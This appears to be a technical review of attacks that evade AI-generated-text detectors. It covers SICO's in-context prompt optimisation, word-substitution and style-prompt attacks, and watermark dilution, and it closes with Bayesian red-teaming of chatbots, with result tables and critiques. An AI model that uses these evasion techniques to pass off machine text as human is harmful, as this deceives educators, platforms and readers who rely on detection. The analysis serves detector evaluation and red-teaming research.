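SICO's greedy step lowers P_AI(y_ic), the detector's score for the examples in the prompt. But the user wants a low P_AI(LLM(p ⊕ x)), the score for what the model writes when it gets a new input. SICO's second objective, utility, measures how well the prompt achieves this.

It makes sense to use both measures because scoring an altered example takes only one query to the detector, while calculating a prompt's utility also requires the language model to generate 32 new texts. SICO can therefore try thousands of substitutions using the example scores, then use the prompt's utility to decide whether to keep the result. But the example scores are a useful guide only if low-scoring examples lead the model to write low-scoring answers.

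Examples that get low scores from a detector don't always make a model's output harder to detect. Human writing usually gets low scores from a working detector, but when Lu and colleagues used human texts as the examples in a SICO-Para prompt, the average AUC of three detectors rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.863, so the AI texts became a little easier to detect. The researchers suspect that the human texts differed from each other in too many ways for the model to pick up a common style.

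Another possible reason is that pairs of human and model text on the same topic would be poor demonstrations of paraphrasing for SICO-Para, because the human text is not a rewrite of the model's. Repeating the test with SICO-Gen, where a human answer naturally matches its question, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

Single-word swaps raise a similar difficulty. Replacing "small" with "little" may lower the score of an answer about watering a fern, but the model can reuse that swap in an answer about boiling an egg only if that answer also describes something as small. A general habit, such as choosing less predictable words or varying sentence length, could carry over. The greedy step cannot distinguish a swap that demonstrates such a habit from one that only lowers the score of a single sentence.

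The greedy step optimises each example separately, and nothing in its objective keeps the eight alike. A round could therefore lower all eight scores while making the examples more varied in style. If Lu and colleagues are right that varied examples are hard to imitate, this could make the prompt worse, and the problem would show up only when SICO calculated the new prompt's utility.

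## What the SICO experiments found

Lu and colleagues tested SICO on three kinds of writing. For academic writing, GPT-3.5 completed a Wikipedia paragraph from its first 30 words. For question answering, it answered questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit posts that ask for simple explanations. For fake reviews, it wrote a review using a business name and five keywords from a real Yelp review. Each task had 200 texts by GPT-3.5 and 200 by people.

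Two of the six detectors were RoBERTa models: the proxy, trained on GPT-3.5 text, and an older one that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 text. Two more, DetectGPT and Log-Rank, were statistical. The last two were online services, GPTZero and OpenAI's detector, as they stood in May 2023.

For comparison, the researchers rewrote the same AI texts in four other ways. Two used Parrot and DIPPER, which are models built for paraphrasing. The other two used GPT-3.5 itself, with either the instruction "Paraphrase this" or a longer, human-written prompt designed to fool detectors.

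Lu and colleagues reported that SICO needed 40 human-written examples to build a prompt (eight for the triplets and 32 for the evaluation inputs). Searching for a SICO-Para prompt cost $0.75 to $1.08 on average, depending on the task.

### How far detection fell

Each figure below is the average of the six detectors' AUCs:

| Text | Academic writing | Question answering | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
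| Unaltered GPT-3.5 text | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Parrot | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| DIPPER | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| "Paraphrase this" | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SICO-Para | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SICO-Gen | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

SICO-Para lowered the average AUC by 0.49 to 0.57, while the best of the four other methods lowered it by 0.16 to 0.22. Against every detector on every task, at least one version of SICO did better than all four.

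DIPPER was less effective than its reputation suggested. It made text easier for the GPT-2 detector to recognise in all three tasks, raising both the AUC and the detection rate at 5% false positives. Shill and Nandi later tested nine newer detectors and found that DIPPER raised the AUC of five, although all nine caught fewer AI texts at 1% false positives. The hand-written prompt evaded detection better than DIPPER on questions and reviews, but SICO-Para still beat it by more than 0.3.

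The attack transferred well to detectors that the search had not used. Averaged over the three tasks and both versions of SICO, the proxy's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.41, and the average for the other five detectors fell from 0.88 to 0.40. The highest AUC for any detector against SICO was 0.67, which the proxy scored on answers from SICO-Gen.

SICO-Para beat SICO-Gen against both statistical detectors in every task. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because statistical detectors are given the finished text but not the prompt. In SICO-Para the prompt contains the original AI text, which strongly influences the model's choice of words, so a detector without that text misestimates how predictable each word was. This would also explain why "Paraphrase this" cut DetectGPT's AUC on academic writing from 0.83 to 0.57 but the proxy's only from 0.91 to 0.88.

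Lu and colleagues also claim that SICO's lead over the other methods grows with the strength of the detector, citing a correlation of 0.47 (p = 0.048). The evidence for this is thin, because the 18 data points are the same six detectors counted once for each task, so they are not independent, and the p-value is barely below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

### What an AUC below 0.5 means

Lu and colleagues report 36 AUCs for SICO text, and 25 of them are below 0.5, so in most cases the detector tended to rate human text as more likely to be AI-generated than SICO text.

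Lu and colleagues set a threshold low enough for Log-Rank to catch 90% of unaltered AI paragraphs. At that threshold, it flagged 28.5% of the human paragraphs but only 2% of the SICO-Para ones. Between those two groups, a high Log-Rank score therefore suggested that a person had written the paragraph.

The score can therefore still help identify SICO text. An operator could in principle use two thresholds and flag texts that score unusually low as well as unusually high. But the lower threshold would lead the operator to wrongly flag the people whose writing least resembles a language model's, and the operator would have to move it whenever an attacker aimed for a more moderate score. Training a second classifier on SICO text, as Lu and colleagues did, makes more direct use of what distinguishes that text.

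An AUC close to 0.5, the level expected from chance, can also be misleading. Log-Rank had an AUC of 0.535 on SICO-Gen answers, but at a threshold that flagged 5% of human answers, it caught 26% of the SICO-Gen answers, compared with 5% for random guessing. Someone handing in a single answer would therefore have run a real risk of being caught. The SICO-Gen scores must have been widely spread, with about a quarter of the answers looking more machine-made than almost all the human answers and many others looking very human.

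At a 5% false positive rate, the six detectors identified an average of 63% of unaltered answers, 21% of SICO-Gen answers and 7% of SICO-Para answers.

Some detectors caught little AI text even before the attack. In the academic task, GPTZero had an AUC of 0.78 but caught only 6.5% of unaltered AI paragraphs at the same false-positive setting. SICO-Para reduced the detection rate to zero, which would have made little difference to a school using GPTZero at that threshold.

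### Which parts of the prompt mattered

To find out what each part of SICO contributes, Lu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. They did this only for SICO-Para on academic writing, with three detectors: the proxy, OpenAI's service and DetectGPT. The table adds the result for "Paraphrase this" on the same three detectors:

| How GPT-3.5 rewrote the text | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.844 |
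| Human texts as examples | 0.863 |
| "Paraphrase this" | 0.713 |
| Style description, no examples | 0.593 |
| Style description and unoptimised examples | 0.585 |
| Optimised examples, no style description | 0.368 |
| Full SICO prompt | 0.292 |

The full prompt lowered the AUC by 0.552. Ordinary paraphrasing accounts for about 0.13 of that, and the style description for about another 0.12. These two figures are approximate because SICO words its paraphrasing instruction differently. The eight examples made almost no difference before optimisation, but optimising them lowered the AUC by a further 0.293, slightly more than half of the total.

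This is good evidence that low-scoring examples lead the model to write low-scoring text, as SICO's greedy step assumes. The effect was not limited to the proxy. Without the optimisation, AUC was 0.361 higher for the proxy, 0.364 higher for DetectGPT, and only 0.154 higher for OpenAI's detector.

Removing the style description from the finished prompt reduced its gain in evading detection by only 0.076. This figure understates the description's importance, because GPT-3.5 had already used it to write the eight examples that remained in the prompt.

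### Why human examples failed

Human texts did not help as examples. The AUC rose by 0.019, but this is too small to show that they made detection easier, since an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 200 texts of each kind.

Lu and colleagues' explanation, that human texts are too varied to imitate, does not fit the other results very well. If the model had only failed to pick up a style, it should have produced ordinary paraphrases, which had an average AUC of 0.713. Instead, its output with human examples was about as detectable as text that nobody had rewritten. The gap was especially wide for DetectGPT, which had an AUC of 0.847 for the human-example prompt and 0.569 for "Paraphrase this".

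The unoptimised examples also count against the explanation, because uniformity alone did not make them useful. GPT-3.5 wrote all eight from one description, so they were probably more alike than eight Wikipedia paragraphs by different people, but they lowered the AUC by only 0.008 compared with using no examples.

The mismatch within each example explains the numbers better, since the human and AI paragraphs share only their first 30 words. A model that imitated these pairs would keep the opening and write a new continuation, which would score like ordinary AI text. Reading the outputs would show whether GPT-3.5 did this.

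In *Self-Disguise Attack*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested a related method that gives the model examples written by another model, all meant to evade a proxy detector. Without any style description, these examples cut the average detection rate of four detectors by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. This confirms that machine-written examples can work, but it does not settle why human-written ones failed, because Zhou and colleagues' examples were more uniform than human texts and had no mismatched pairs.

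### Other proxy detectors and other models

Lu and colleagues repeated the academic-writing search with DetectGPT as the proxy and then with GPTZero. The average AUC over all six detectors was 0.29 with DetectGPT and 0.40 with GPTZero, compared with 0.27 for the original proxy.

Using a detector as the proxy in the search did not clearly help SICO evade that detector. GPTZero's AUC was 0.299 with GPTZero as the proxy, 0.290 with the RoBERTa detector and 0.244 with DetectGPT. DetectGPT's AUC was also slightly lower with the RoBERTa detector as the proxy than with DetectGPT itself. The three searches may have found similar styles, but with only one reported prompt per proxy, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

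The choice of language model made more difference. Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, lowered the average AUC across the six detectors only to 0.49. It did reasonably well against four of them, but the AUC fell by only 0.07 for the GPT-2 detector, to 0.78, and by 0.10 for OpenAI's, to 0.69. Lu and colleagues describe a drop of about 0.4 as typical of these tests.

WizardLM, another model of the same size, was also weaker than GPT-3.5 on all three tasks. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 against some detectors and worse against others, and the detectors' average AUC was slightly higher with GPT-4 on every task. SICO seems to need a model that is good enough at imitating examples, but using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 brought no further gain.

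### What human readers thought

Three people rated 50 texts per task from each of four sources. They scored readability from 1 to 5 and judged whether each text did its job:

| Source | Readability: writing / answers / reviews | Task completed: writing / answers / reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DIPPER | 3.52 / 4.12 / 3.42 | 70.6% / 100% / 61.6% |
| SICO-Para | 3.68 / 4.36 / 3.58 | 82.0% / 100% / 72.4% |
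| SICO-Gen | 3.84 / 4.28 / 3.70 | 93.6% / 100% / 69.6% |
| People | 3.92 / 4.36 / 3.60 | 98.2% / 100% / 73.8% |

SICO's text was about as readable as human text, even though the search has no term for quality. The evidence that it completed tasks as well as people did is weaker. Lu and colleagues emphasise averages over the three tasks, where SICO-Para trails people by 5.9 percentage points, but the gap on academic writing alone is 16 points.

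The criteria were also easy to meet. An answer counted as complete if it was relevant to the question "regardless of correctness", so every source scored 100%. This score can hide errors. In one published example, two relevant answers contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. Asked why changing the screen resolution harms a computer, ordinary GPT-3.5 replied that it does not, while SICO-Gen accepted the premise and warned of possible irreparable damage to the graphics hardware.

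The raters did not see unaltered GPT-3.5 text in this test either, so their scores cannot show how much SICO lowers quality. SICO-Para has one indirect measure, which is the similarity between each text and its rewrite as scored by a sentence encoder. It scored between 0.964 and 0.976, a little better than Parrot and DIPPER but worse than "Paraphrase this". Research on synonym attacks found that encoders are a poor check on meaning, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the rewrites kept the details.

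In a separate test, three people who had all used ChatGPT guessed whether texts were machine-made:

| Source | Writing judged AI | Answers judged AI | Reviews judged AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GPT-3.5 | 24% | 52% | 54% |
| DIPPER | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| SICO-Gen | 22% | 14% | 37% |
| People | 18% | 13% | 22% |

The judges found SICO-Gen's answers almost as convincing as human ones. They were more suspicious of its reviews than of real reviews, but less suspicious than they were of ordinary AI reviews. We can conclude little from the academic task, because the judges rarely recognised even the unaltered AI paragraphs.

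### How general the results are

Lu and colleagues write that a finished prompt can be "universally used against a wide range of detectors". Their evidence supports this for the six detectors they chose, but each prompt was built for a single task. They did not test whether a prompt built for reviews would also disguise an essay, and there is little reason to expect that it would, given its examples and instructions.

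The detectors have also changed. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy". DetectGPT has a faster successor, Fast-DetectGPT, which Shill and Nandi say computes the same thing in a single pass. GPTZero is still running, and *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) uses it to score text. However, a result from May 2023 cannot show how well the current version would perform.

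Two later studies found much smaller effects, although neither is a direct replication. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for detectors, included part of SICO under the name "ICO prompting" and pooled the results with those from ordinary prompting with examples. The average AUC of the statistical detectors fell only from 0.777 to 0.757, and that of the trained detectors from 0.994 to 0.991. Log-Rank still had an AUC of 0.86, whereas SICO-Para had reduced it to 0.147 on academic writing.

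The trained detectors had an advantage because Wu and colleagues trained them on text from the benchmark. That advantage does not explain the results for Log-Rank. If ICO prompting leaves out the substitutions, as its name suggests, its small effect is consistent with the ablation, in which unoptimised examples also added almost nothing. Pooling would have diluted any larger effect.

Zhou and colleagues used SICO as a baseline with three newer models, Qwen-max, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their proxy was the same RoBERTa detector that Lu and colleagues had used. These are the shares of AI texts that each detector caught, with ordinary output first and SICO output second:

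| Detector | Qwen-max | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa proxy | 27% → 19% | 38.5% → 0% | 10.5% → 0% |
| MPU | 80.5% → 66% | 84.5% → 61.5% | 39% → 26.5% |
| RADAR | 36.5% → 100% | 48% → 95% | 56.5% → 92% |
| DeTeCtive | 98.5% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 99.5% |

SICO evaded the proxy and helped somewhat against MPU, a detector designed to handle short texts, but it made the output far easier for RADAR to catch. RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphrasing model, which may have taught it to recognise this kind of rewriting. RADAR was probably not just flagging everything, because it flagged few human texts in the RAID benchmark at the fixed threshold of 0.5 that Zhou and colleagues used. DeTeCtive, which compares writing styles, caught nearly all the AI texts with or without SICO, but it may have been flagging human texts as well.

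These results count against the word "universally", but how strongly depends on what Zhou and colleagues ran. They describe SICO's in-context examples as "manually designed", but SICO produces them by automated search. If they reused existing examples instead of repeating the search for each new model and task, they tested how well an old prompt carries over. A fair replication would run the full search on a current model, then test the resulting prompt on detectors the search had not used, such as RADAR.

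## Word substitution compared with a searched style prompt

SICO uses word substitution to build a reusable prompt. In *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested word substitution and reusable prompts separately. Their first attack, like TextFooler, replaces words in finished text and starts over for each new text. Their second attack searches once for an instruction and a reference passage that the user can add to any later request, so that the model writes in a style the detector tends to miss.

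### The two objectives

In the word attack, a language model G has written a text Y, and a detector f gives it a score between 0 and 1. A helper model, G′, suggests replacements for individual words. The attack looks for

Y′ = the permitted version of Y with the lowest f(Y′)

A version is permitted if every word is either the original or one of the helper's suggestions for that position, and the number of changed words stays within a limit. Shi and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the words, not counting stop words and proper nouns, which came to about seven changes per text. The search can always keep the original word, so it never has to make a harmful swap. Only the helper's suggestions constrain meaning, because the objective does not measure whether Y′ has the same meaning as Y.

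The random version picks word swaps without querying the detector. The evolutionary version picks them with a genetic search like that of Alzantot and colleagues, using ten variants at a time and 70 detector queries per text.

The prompt attack has a different objective:

X_p* = the added prompt X_p with the lowest (1 / n) × Σ 1[f(G(X_i ⊕ X_p)) ≥ τ]

Here X_1 to X_n are 50 training requests, τ is the detector's threshold, and 1[…] equals 1 if the detector flags the model's output and 0 if it doesn't. The search therefore minimises the share of outputs that the detector flags.

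The added prompt consists of an instruction to imitate the style of a passage, followed by the passage itself. The search begins with a hand-written instruction and a pool of 50 ordinary outputs, sorted by detector score. In each of five rounds, it tries the five lowest-scoring outputs in the pool as the passage and keeps the best. It then has the model reword the instruction in five ways and again keeps the best. Every new output joins the pool, so text written under one prompt can become the passage in the next. The search rejects any prompt that leads the model to copy more than a fifth of the passage's words, not counting stop words.

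### A helper that the detector also covers

Earlier paraphrasing attacks used a rewriting model whose output no detector was designed to catch. Shi and colleagues assume that the detector covers the model helping the attacker as well as the model that wrote the original text. If every capable model had a detector, rewriting a whole text with another model might only replace one detectable text with another. Swapping single words avoids this because the result is a mixture that neither model would have written alone.

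The assumption was less strict than it sounds in most of the DetectGPT tests, where the helper was ChatGPT. DetectGPT hardly detected ChatGPT's text, with an AUC of only 0.56 on its unaltered news text and 0.55 on its answers. The assumption was stricter in the watermark tests, where the helper was a watermarked version of LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta. The watermark detector's AUC on that model's own text was between 0.89 and 0.996.

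### How much the detector's feedback adds

Shi and colleagues had three models continue news articles from their first sentences and answer ELI5 questions, with 100 texts per test. These are DetectGPT's AUCs:

| Text | Unaltered | DIPPER | Random swaps | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, news | 0.844 | 0.352 | 0.259 | 0.039 |
| GPT-2 XL, answers | 0.706 | 0.367 | 0.212 | 0.038 |
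| ChatGPT, news | 0.560 | 0.346 | 0.256 | 0.045 |
| ChatGPT, answers | 0.550 | 0.395 | 0.122 | 0.065 |
| LLaMA-65B, news | 0.593 | 0.490 | 0.255 | 0.099 |
| LLaMA-65B, answers | 0.605 | 0.531 | 0.314 | 0.186 |

On GPT-2 XL's news text, random swaps account for nearly three-quarters of the total fall in AUC. The reason lies in how DetectGPT works. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, define its basic score as

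log-probability of the text − average log-probability of slightly altered versions

A language model tends to write text to which it assigns a higher probability than close alternatives, so altering that text usually lowers its probability. Suppose an AI text has a log-probability of −100 and its altered versions average −110, which gives a DetectGPT score of 10. If substituting a few odd synonyms lowers the text's log-probability to −125, DetectGPT's alterations may replace some of them with more natural words, so that the altered versions average −124. The score is then −1, which could easily be lower than that of a human text.

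The number of changed words is only part of the explanation. Mitchell and colleagues replaced nearly a quarter of the words in AI-written news articles, and DetectGPT's AUC stayed above 0.8. But they replaced five-word spans with text that another model had written to fit the gap, which probably made the articles more fluent than isolated synonyms would have. They also scored each article with the model that had originally written it, whereas Shi and colleagues used GPT-Neo throughout. DetectGPT is less accurate when the scoring model is not the one that wrote the text.

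After random word swaps, a RoBERTa detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text missed only 2% of the AI texts it had previously identified. It missed 4% after DIPPER's paraphrasing and 68% after swaps chosen by evolutionary search. Shi and colleagues suspect that random changes seldom disturb the patterns that such a detector learns in training. A tester who tried only random swaps would have concluded that word substitution hardly affected the detector.

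The gap between 2% and 68% shows that consulting the detector helped a great deal, but not that the evolutionary procedure did. The random attack had one try per text, while the search could keep the best of about 70 variants. If each random try had an independent 2% chance of success, 70 tries would succeed at least once 76% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because some texts are much easier to disguise than others and so the tries are not independent. Comparing the search with the best of 70 random versions of each text would show how much the evolutionary procedure adds.

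### Three attacks on OpenAI's classifier

Shi and colleagues tested both word attacks and the style prompt on ChatGPT's text, using the classifier that OpenAI offered to the public in 2023. The detection rates are for a threshold of 0.9, above which OpenAI's labels were "possibly" and "likely" AI-written:

| Text | News: AUC | News: detected | Answers: AUC | Answers: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
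| Unaltered | 0.888 | 30% | 0.871 | 54% |
| ChatGPT paraphrase | 0.800 | 14% | 0.762 | 27% |
| Random swaps | 0.699 | 2% | 0.590 | 2% |
| Evolutionary search | 0.434 | 0% | 0.315 | 0% |
| Style prompt | 0.549 | 5% | 0.667 | 21% |

Feedback lowered the AUC by about 0.27 more than random swaps did, but detection at this threshold could hardly fall further because random swaps had already reduced it to 2%.

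Shi and colleagues describe the style prompt as "more efficient and equally effective". It is more efficient, since it needs no detector queries after the search, but "equally effective" overstates its results on the answers, where the classifier caught 21 of 100 texts written with the prompt and only two of those with random word swaps.

OpenAI's classifier was already weak when it launched in January 2023. The launch notice, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reported that the classifier labelled 26% of AI texts in a challenging test set as "likely AI-written", along with 9% of human texts. OpenAI also warned that people could edit AI text to evade it. Shi and colleagues used the version available in early July, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the classifier, so nobody can repeat these tests.

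### Watermarks under substitution

The watermark in these experiments uses each token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list for the next token. Before the model picks that next token, the program adds a bonus, δ, to the scores of the green ones. The detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens:

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. With γ at 0.5, an ordinary text of 100 tokens should have about 50 green ones. If a watermarked text has 70, then z = (70 − 50) / 5 = 4, which is very unlikely by chance. If an attacker replaces 20 of the green tokens and half of the replacements are also green, the count falls to 60 and z to 2. Each swap also changes the green list for the following token, so z could fall further.

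This helps explain why a watermarked helper can still be useful. The helper favours words that are green in its own list of suggestions, but these words follow different tokens in the target text, so they are green there only about as often as any other word.

Shi and colleagues attacked watermarks by replacing the words a language model was most uncertain about, rather than by running the evolutionary search. They chose these words because the green bonus affects the choice of token most when several are nearly tied. This lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.21 across two models, two kinds of text and two values of δ, whereas random swaps lowered DetectGPT's AUC by 0.29 to 0.59.

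The detection rate at a strict threshold fell more than the AUC. For GPT-2 XL's news text with δ at 1.5, the AUC fell from 0.994 to 0.916, while the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 96% to 35%. This rate fell by more than half in six of the eight tests.

Shi and colleagues see "a clear trend" for watermarks to be more robust than the other detectors, though they note that the three types are not strictly comparable. Their results are more mixed. Without feedback, word swaps fooled the trained GPT-2 detector only 2% of the time. The search raised that figure to 68%, but they never tried it on the watermark.

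On the other hand, the tests used short texts and a fairly weak watermark. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, show how a longer text can make up for a diluted watermark. If the share of green tokens is a fraction ε higher than expected, the length needed to reach a given z is

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

In the example above, the swaps lowered the green share from 70% to 60%, which halves ε from 0.4 to 0.2. The detector then needs 400 tokens instead of 100 to reach a z of 4. Shi and colleagues kept only the first 100 tokens of each text and set δ to 1.0 or 1.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly set δ to 2.0. After GPT-3.5 or DIPPER had paraphrased the text, their detector's AUC was above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600.

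Watermarks are also harder to detect in predictable text. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) tested a different kind of watermark on two base models and could still detect it from 35 tokens after random edits to 40–50% of them. They could detect it in only about a quarter of the responses from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, although the median response was around 100 tokens long. Alpaca's responses were more predictable, which left less room for a watermark to influence the choice of words.

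The results depend heavily on whether the helper model is watermarked. Lu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which had no watermark, to rewrite watermarked GPT-2 text. The instruction "Paraphrase this" alone cut detection from 99% to 18%, and a SICO prompt cut it to 14%. Most of the effect came from having an unwatermarked model choose new words, and SICO's search added little. If GPT-3.5 had been watermarked, the rewritten text would have contained a new watermark.

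### Breast cancer and bone cancer

Three crowdworkers rated 20 texts from each source for fluency and plausibility, on scales from 1 to 3. These are the averages for the attacks on OpenAI's classifier:

| Text | News: fluency / plausibility | Answers: fluency / plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.79 / 2.76 | 2.78 / 2.87 |
| ChatGPT paraphrase | 2.60 / 2.75 | 2.35 / 2.95 |
| Random swaps | 2.58 / 2.68 | 2.83 / 2.60 |
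| Evolutionary search | 2.49 / 2.68 | 2.65 / 2.63 |
| Style prompt | 2.67 / 2.66 | 2.73 / 2.56 |

Each average comes from only 60 ratings, so differences of less than about 0.2 could be due to chance. All three attacks made the answers less plausible, but the ratings do not show which reduced their plausibility the most. Against DetectGPT, the evolutionary search lowered plausibility more, from 2.76 to 2.40 for news and from 2.87 to 2.42 for answers.

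"Plausible" meant that the text was a believable response to the request. The workers did not judge whether it kept the meaning of the original. In one example from Shi and colleagues, substitution changed that meaning. Watermarked LLaMA-65B had written a news passage about breast cancer research, which said that the disease most often spreads to bone. After substitution, the passage said that bone is "the most common place for bone cancer to metastasize to".

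The first sentence still mentions breast cancer, so the passage now changes subject halfway through and makes a medical claim that the original did not. A phrase describing the disease as often not curable became "usually is not can be treated".

These swaps followed every rule in the objective. "Breast" is neither a stop word nor a proper noun, and the helper had supplied "bone" as a replacement. Both words fit the same gap because each names a part of the body where cancer can start, and the nearby mentions of bone probably made "bone" even more likely. This failure also affected attacks based on masked language models, but here a much larger model supplied the candidates.

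The choice of which words to replace made the problem worse. Words that are hard for a model to predict often carry the most information, so an attack that targets them tends to change the facts in a text before the filler.

SICO's filters would probably have prevented both errors. WordNet does not list "bone" as a synonym of "breast", and a part-of-speech check should reject "can be treated" as a replacement for an adjective. SICO also checks whether words fit their context, but that check could have accepted "bone".

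Shi and colleagues' ratings for this kind of text did not reflect the problem. For news written by watermarked LLaMA-65B, average plausibility was 2.68 both before and after substitution, while fluency fell from 2.65 to 2.45.

ChatGPT, a stronger helper, also made mistakes. In an answer about television packages, its suggestions turned "cable providers" into "Cablegram providers" and "channels" into "avenue". Feedback from the detector may favour such errors, because an odd word can lower the detector's score more than a natural one. The evolutionary search produced less fluent text than random swaps in all four comparisons, although some of the differences were small.

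Shi and colleagues reply that spammers can tolerate slightly worse text. That may be true of clumsy wording, but a text about bone cancer doesn't mean the same thing as one about breast cancer. A test that counts the altered passage as a success shows that the detector misses a text whose meaning has changed, not that it misses the original message in different words.

### The style prompt and SICO

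The style prompt avoids this kind of error because it has no original text to preserve. The model writes a new answer, as it does with SICO-Gen, and the answer only has to suit the request. The two prompts still differ in several ways:

| | Style prompt | SICO |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | An instruction and the choice of one passage | The wording of eight examples |
| Source of feedback | The target detector | A proxy detector |
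| What it minimises | The share of outputs flagged | The average AI probability |
| Texts generated in the search | About 2,550 | 384 |
| Detector queries per finished text | None | None |

The search for a style prompt takes 2,550 requests, from five rounds of ten candidate prompts with 50 requests per candidate, plus the initial pool. SICO generates far fewer texts but has to score thousands of word and sentence substitutions. The evolutionary word attack uses 70 detector queries for every text, so after about 37 texts it has used as many queries as the search for a style prompt.

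The style prompt's search counts flagged outputs, which is closer to what a user wants than averaging all the outputs' scores but gives the search less information. With a threshold of 0.9, a prompt that lowers every score from 0.99 to 0.91 doesn't change the count, while one that lowers every score from 0.91 to 0.89 reduces it to zero. SICO's utility, which averages the scores, would reward the first prompt more.

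The reference passage is the model's own unedited output, which the search picked for its low score. In SICO's ablation, machine-written examples were almost useless until SICO edited them, but nobody had selected those examples individually for their low scores. Selecting passages by score may therefore achieve some of what SICO achieves by substitution. Shi and colleagues did not test the instruction and the passage separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

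Both teams tested OpenAI's classifier on GPT-3.5's answers to ELI5 questions. Shi and colleagues' style prompt lowered its AUC from 0.871 to 0.667, after a search that queried the same classifier. In Lu and colleagues' tests, SICO-Gen lowered the AUC from 0.781 to 0.524 without querying the classifier. The comparison is rough, because the teams used different questions and Shi and colleagues asked for answers of at least 150 words. But SICO's result is more impressive, because its attack had to transfer to a classifier that it was not optimised against.

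## Bayesian red-teaming: word replacement under a query budget

Testers can also use word replacement to look for inputs that make text-generating models give bad replies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* with Bayesian red-teaming, a method that aims to find many different failures of a generative model with few queries.

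The method uses Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching when only a few tests are practical. It uses past results to predict how untested options would score, then tests the most promising ones. Lee, Moon and colleagues had already used Bayesian optimisation to choose word swaps against text classifiers (*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, 2022).

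### Failures minus repetition

The target G replies to an input u, and a classifier R scores the exchange from −1 to 1. Lee and colleagues count any score above 0 as a failure. They aim to find as many failures as possible with a fixed number of queries, provided the failures are not too alike.

Without that condition, a search can keep exploiting one weakness. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues trained a language model to write questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

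Lee and colleagues measure repetition with Self-BLEU, which *Texygen* (2018) introduced. BLEU, a machine translation score, measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set with all the others and averages the results, so a lower value means a more varied set.

For example, "How do I bake bread?" and "How do I bake rolls?" share four of their five words and three of their four word pairs. Lee and colleagues count only single words and pairs, which gives a BLEU of √(4/5 × 3/4), or about 0.77. Researchers usually multiply this by 100.

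Self-BLEU measures repeated wording, so it can miss repeated failures. "How hot should the oven be?" and "What temperature suits a pie?" have no words in common, but a chatbot may get both wrong for the same reason. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) reports that some researchers have also found Self-BLEU poor at detecting when a text generator has collapsed into a few patterns.

At each step, the search looks for the unused input with the highest value of

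L(u) = R(u, G(u)) − λ × Self-BLEU(failures so far, plus u)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search raises λ slightly when its failures become more repetitive than a chosen limit and lowers it when they are comfortably within the limit.

### The surrogate and expected improvement

Calculating R(u, G(u)) requires a query to the target, so the search estimates it with a surrogate, a statistical model that makes predictions without querying the target. Lee and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which represents each input as a list of numbers from a sentence encoder and assumes that inputs with similar lists have similar scores. For any untested input, it gives a normal distribution whose mean μ is the best guess of the score and whose variance σ² is small near tested inputs and larger elsewhere.

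The search can calculate the repetition penalty without querying the target, so the penalty lowers the mean of L(u) but leaves its variance unchanged. To save time, Lee and colleagues approximate the penalty by comparing u with a sample of up to 500 earlier failures.

The search then ranks inputs by expected improvement, the average amount by which each would beat a reference value L⁺, counting any shortfall as zero. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula:

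EI = ΔΦ(Δ/σ) + σφ(Δ/σ)

Δ is the mean of L(u) minus L⁺, Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that value. Frazier (2018) explains in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* that expected improvement rises with both the predicted score and the uncertainty, so the search divides its queries between candidates likely to succeed and candidates whose scores are uncertain.

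L⁺ is usually the best result so far, but Lee and colleagues calculate it by counting every failure as exactly 0 and then subtracting the repetition penalty. Otherwise, one terrible reply would set a standard that milder failures could not beat, although the aim is to collect many failures.

Suppose a recipe chatbot sometimes gives an oven temperature without stating Celsius or Fahrenheit, and the judge scores replies for this fault. The search has already found several failures, λ is 0.5 and L⁺ is −0.20. The surrogate makes these invented predictions for three questions:

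| Question | Mean score | Variance | Overlap with earlier failures | Mean after penalty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake rolls? | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| How hot should the oven be for a pie? | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| What goes well with soup? | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.24 |

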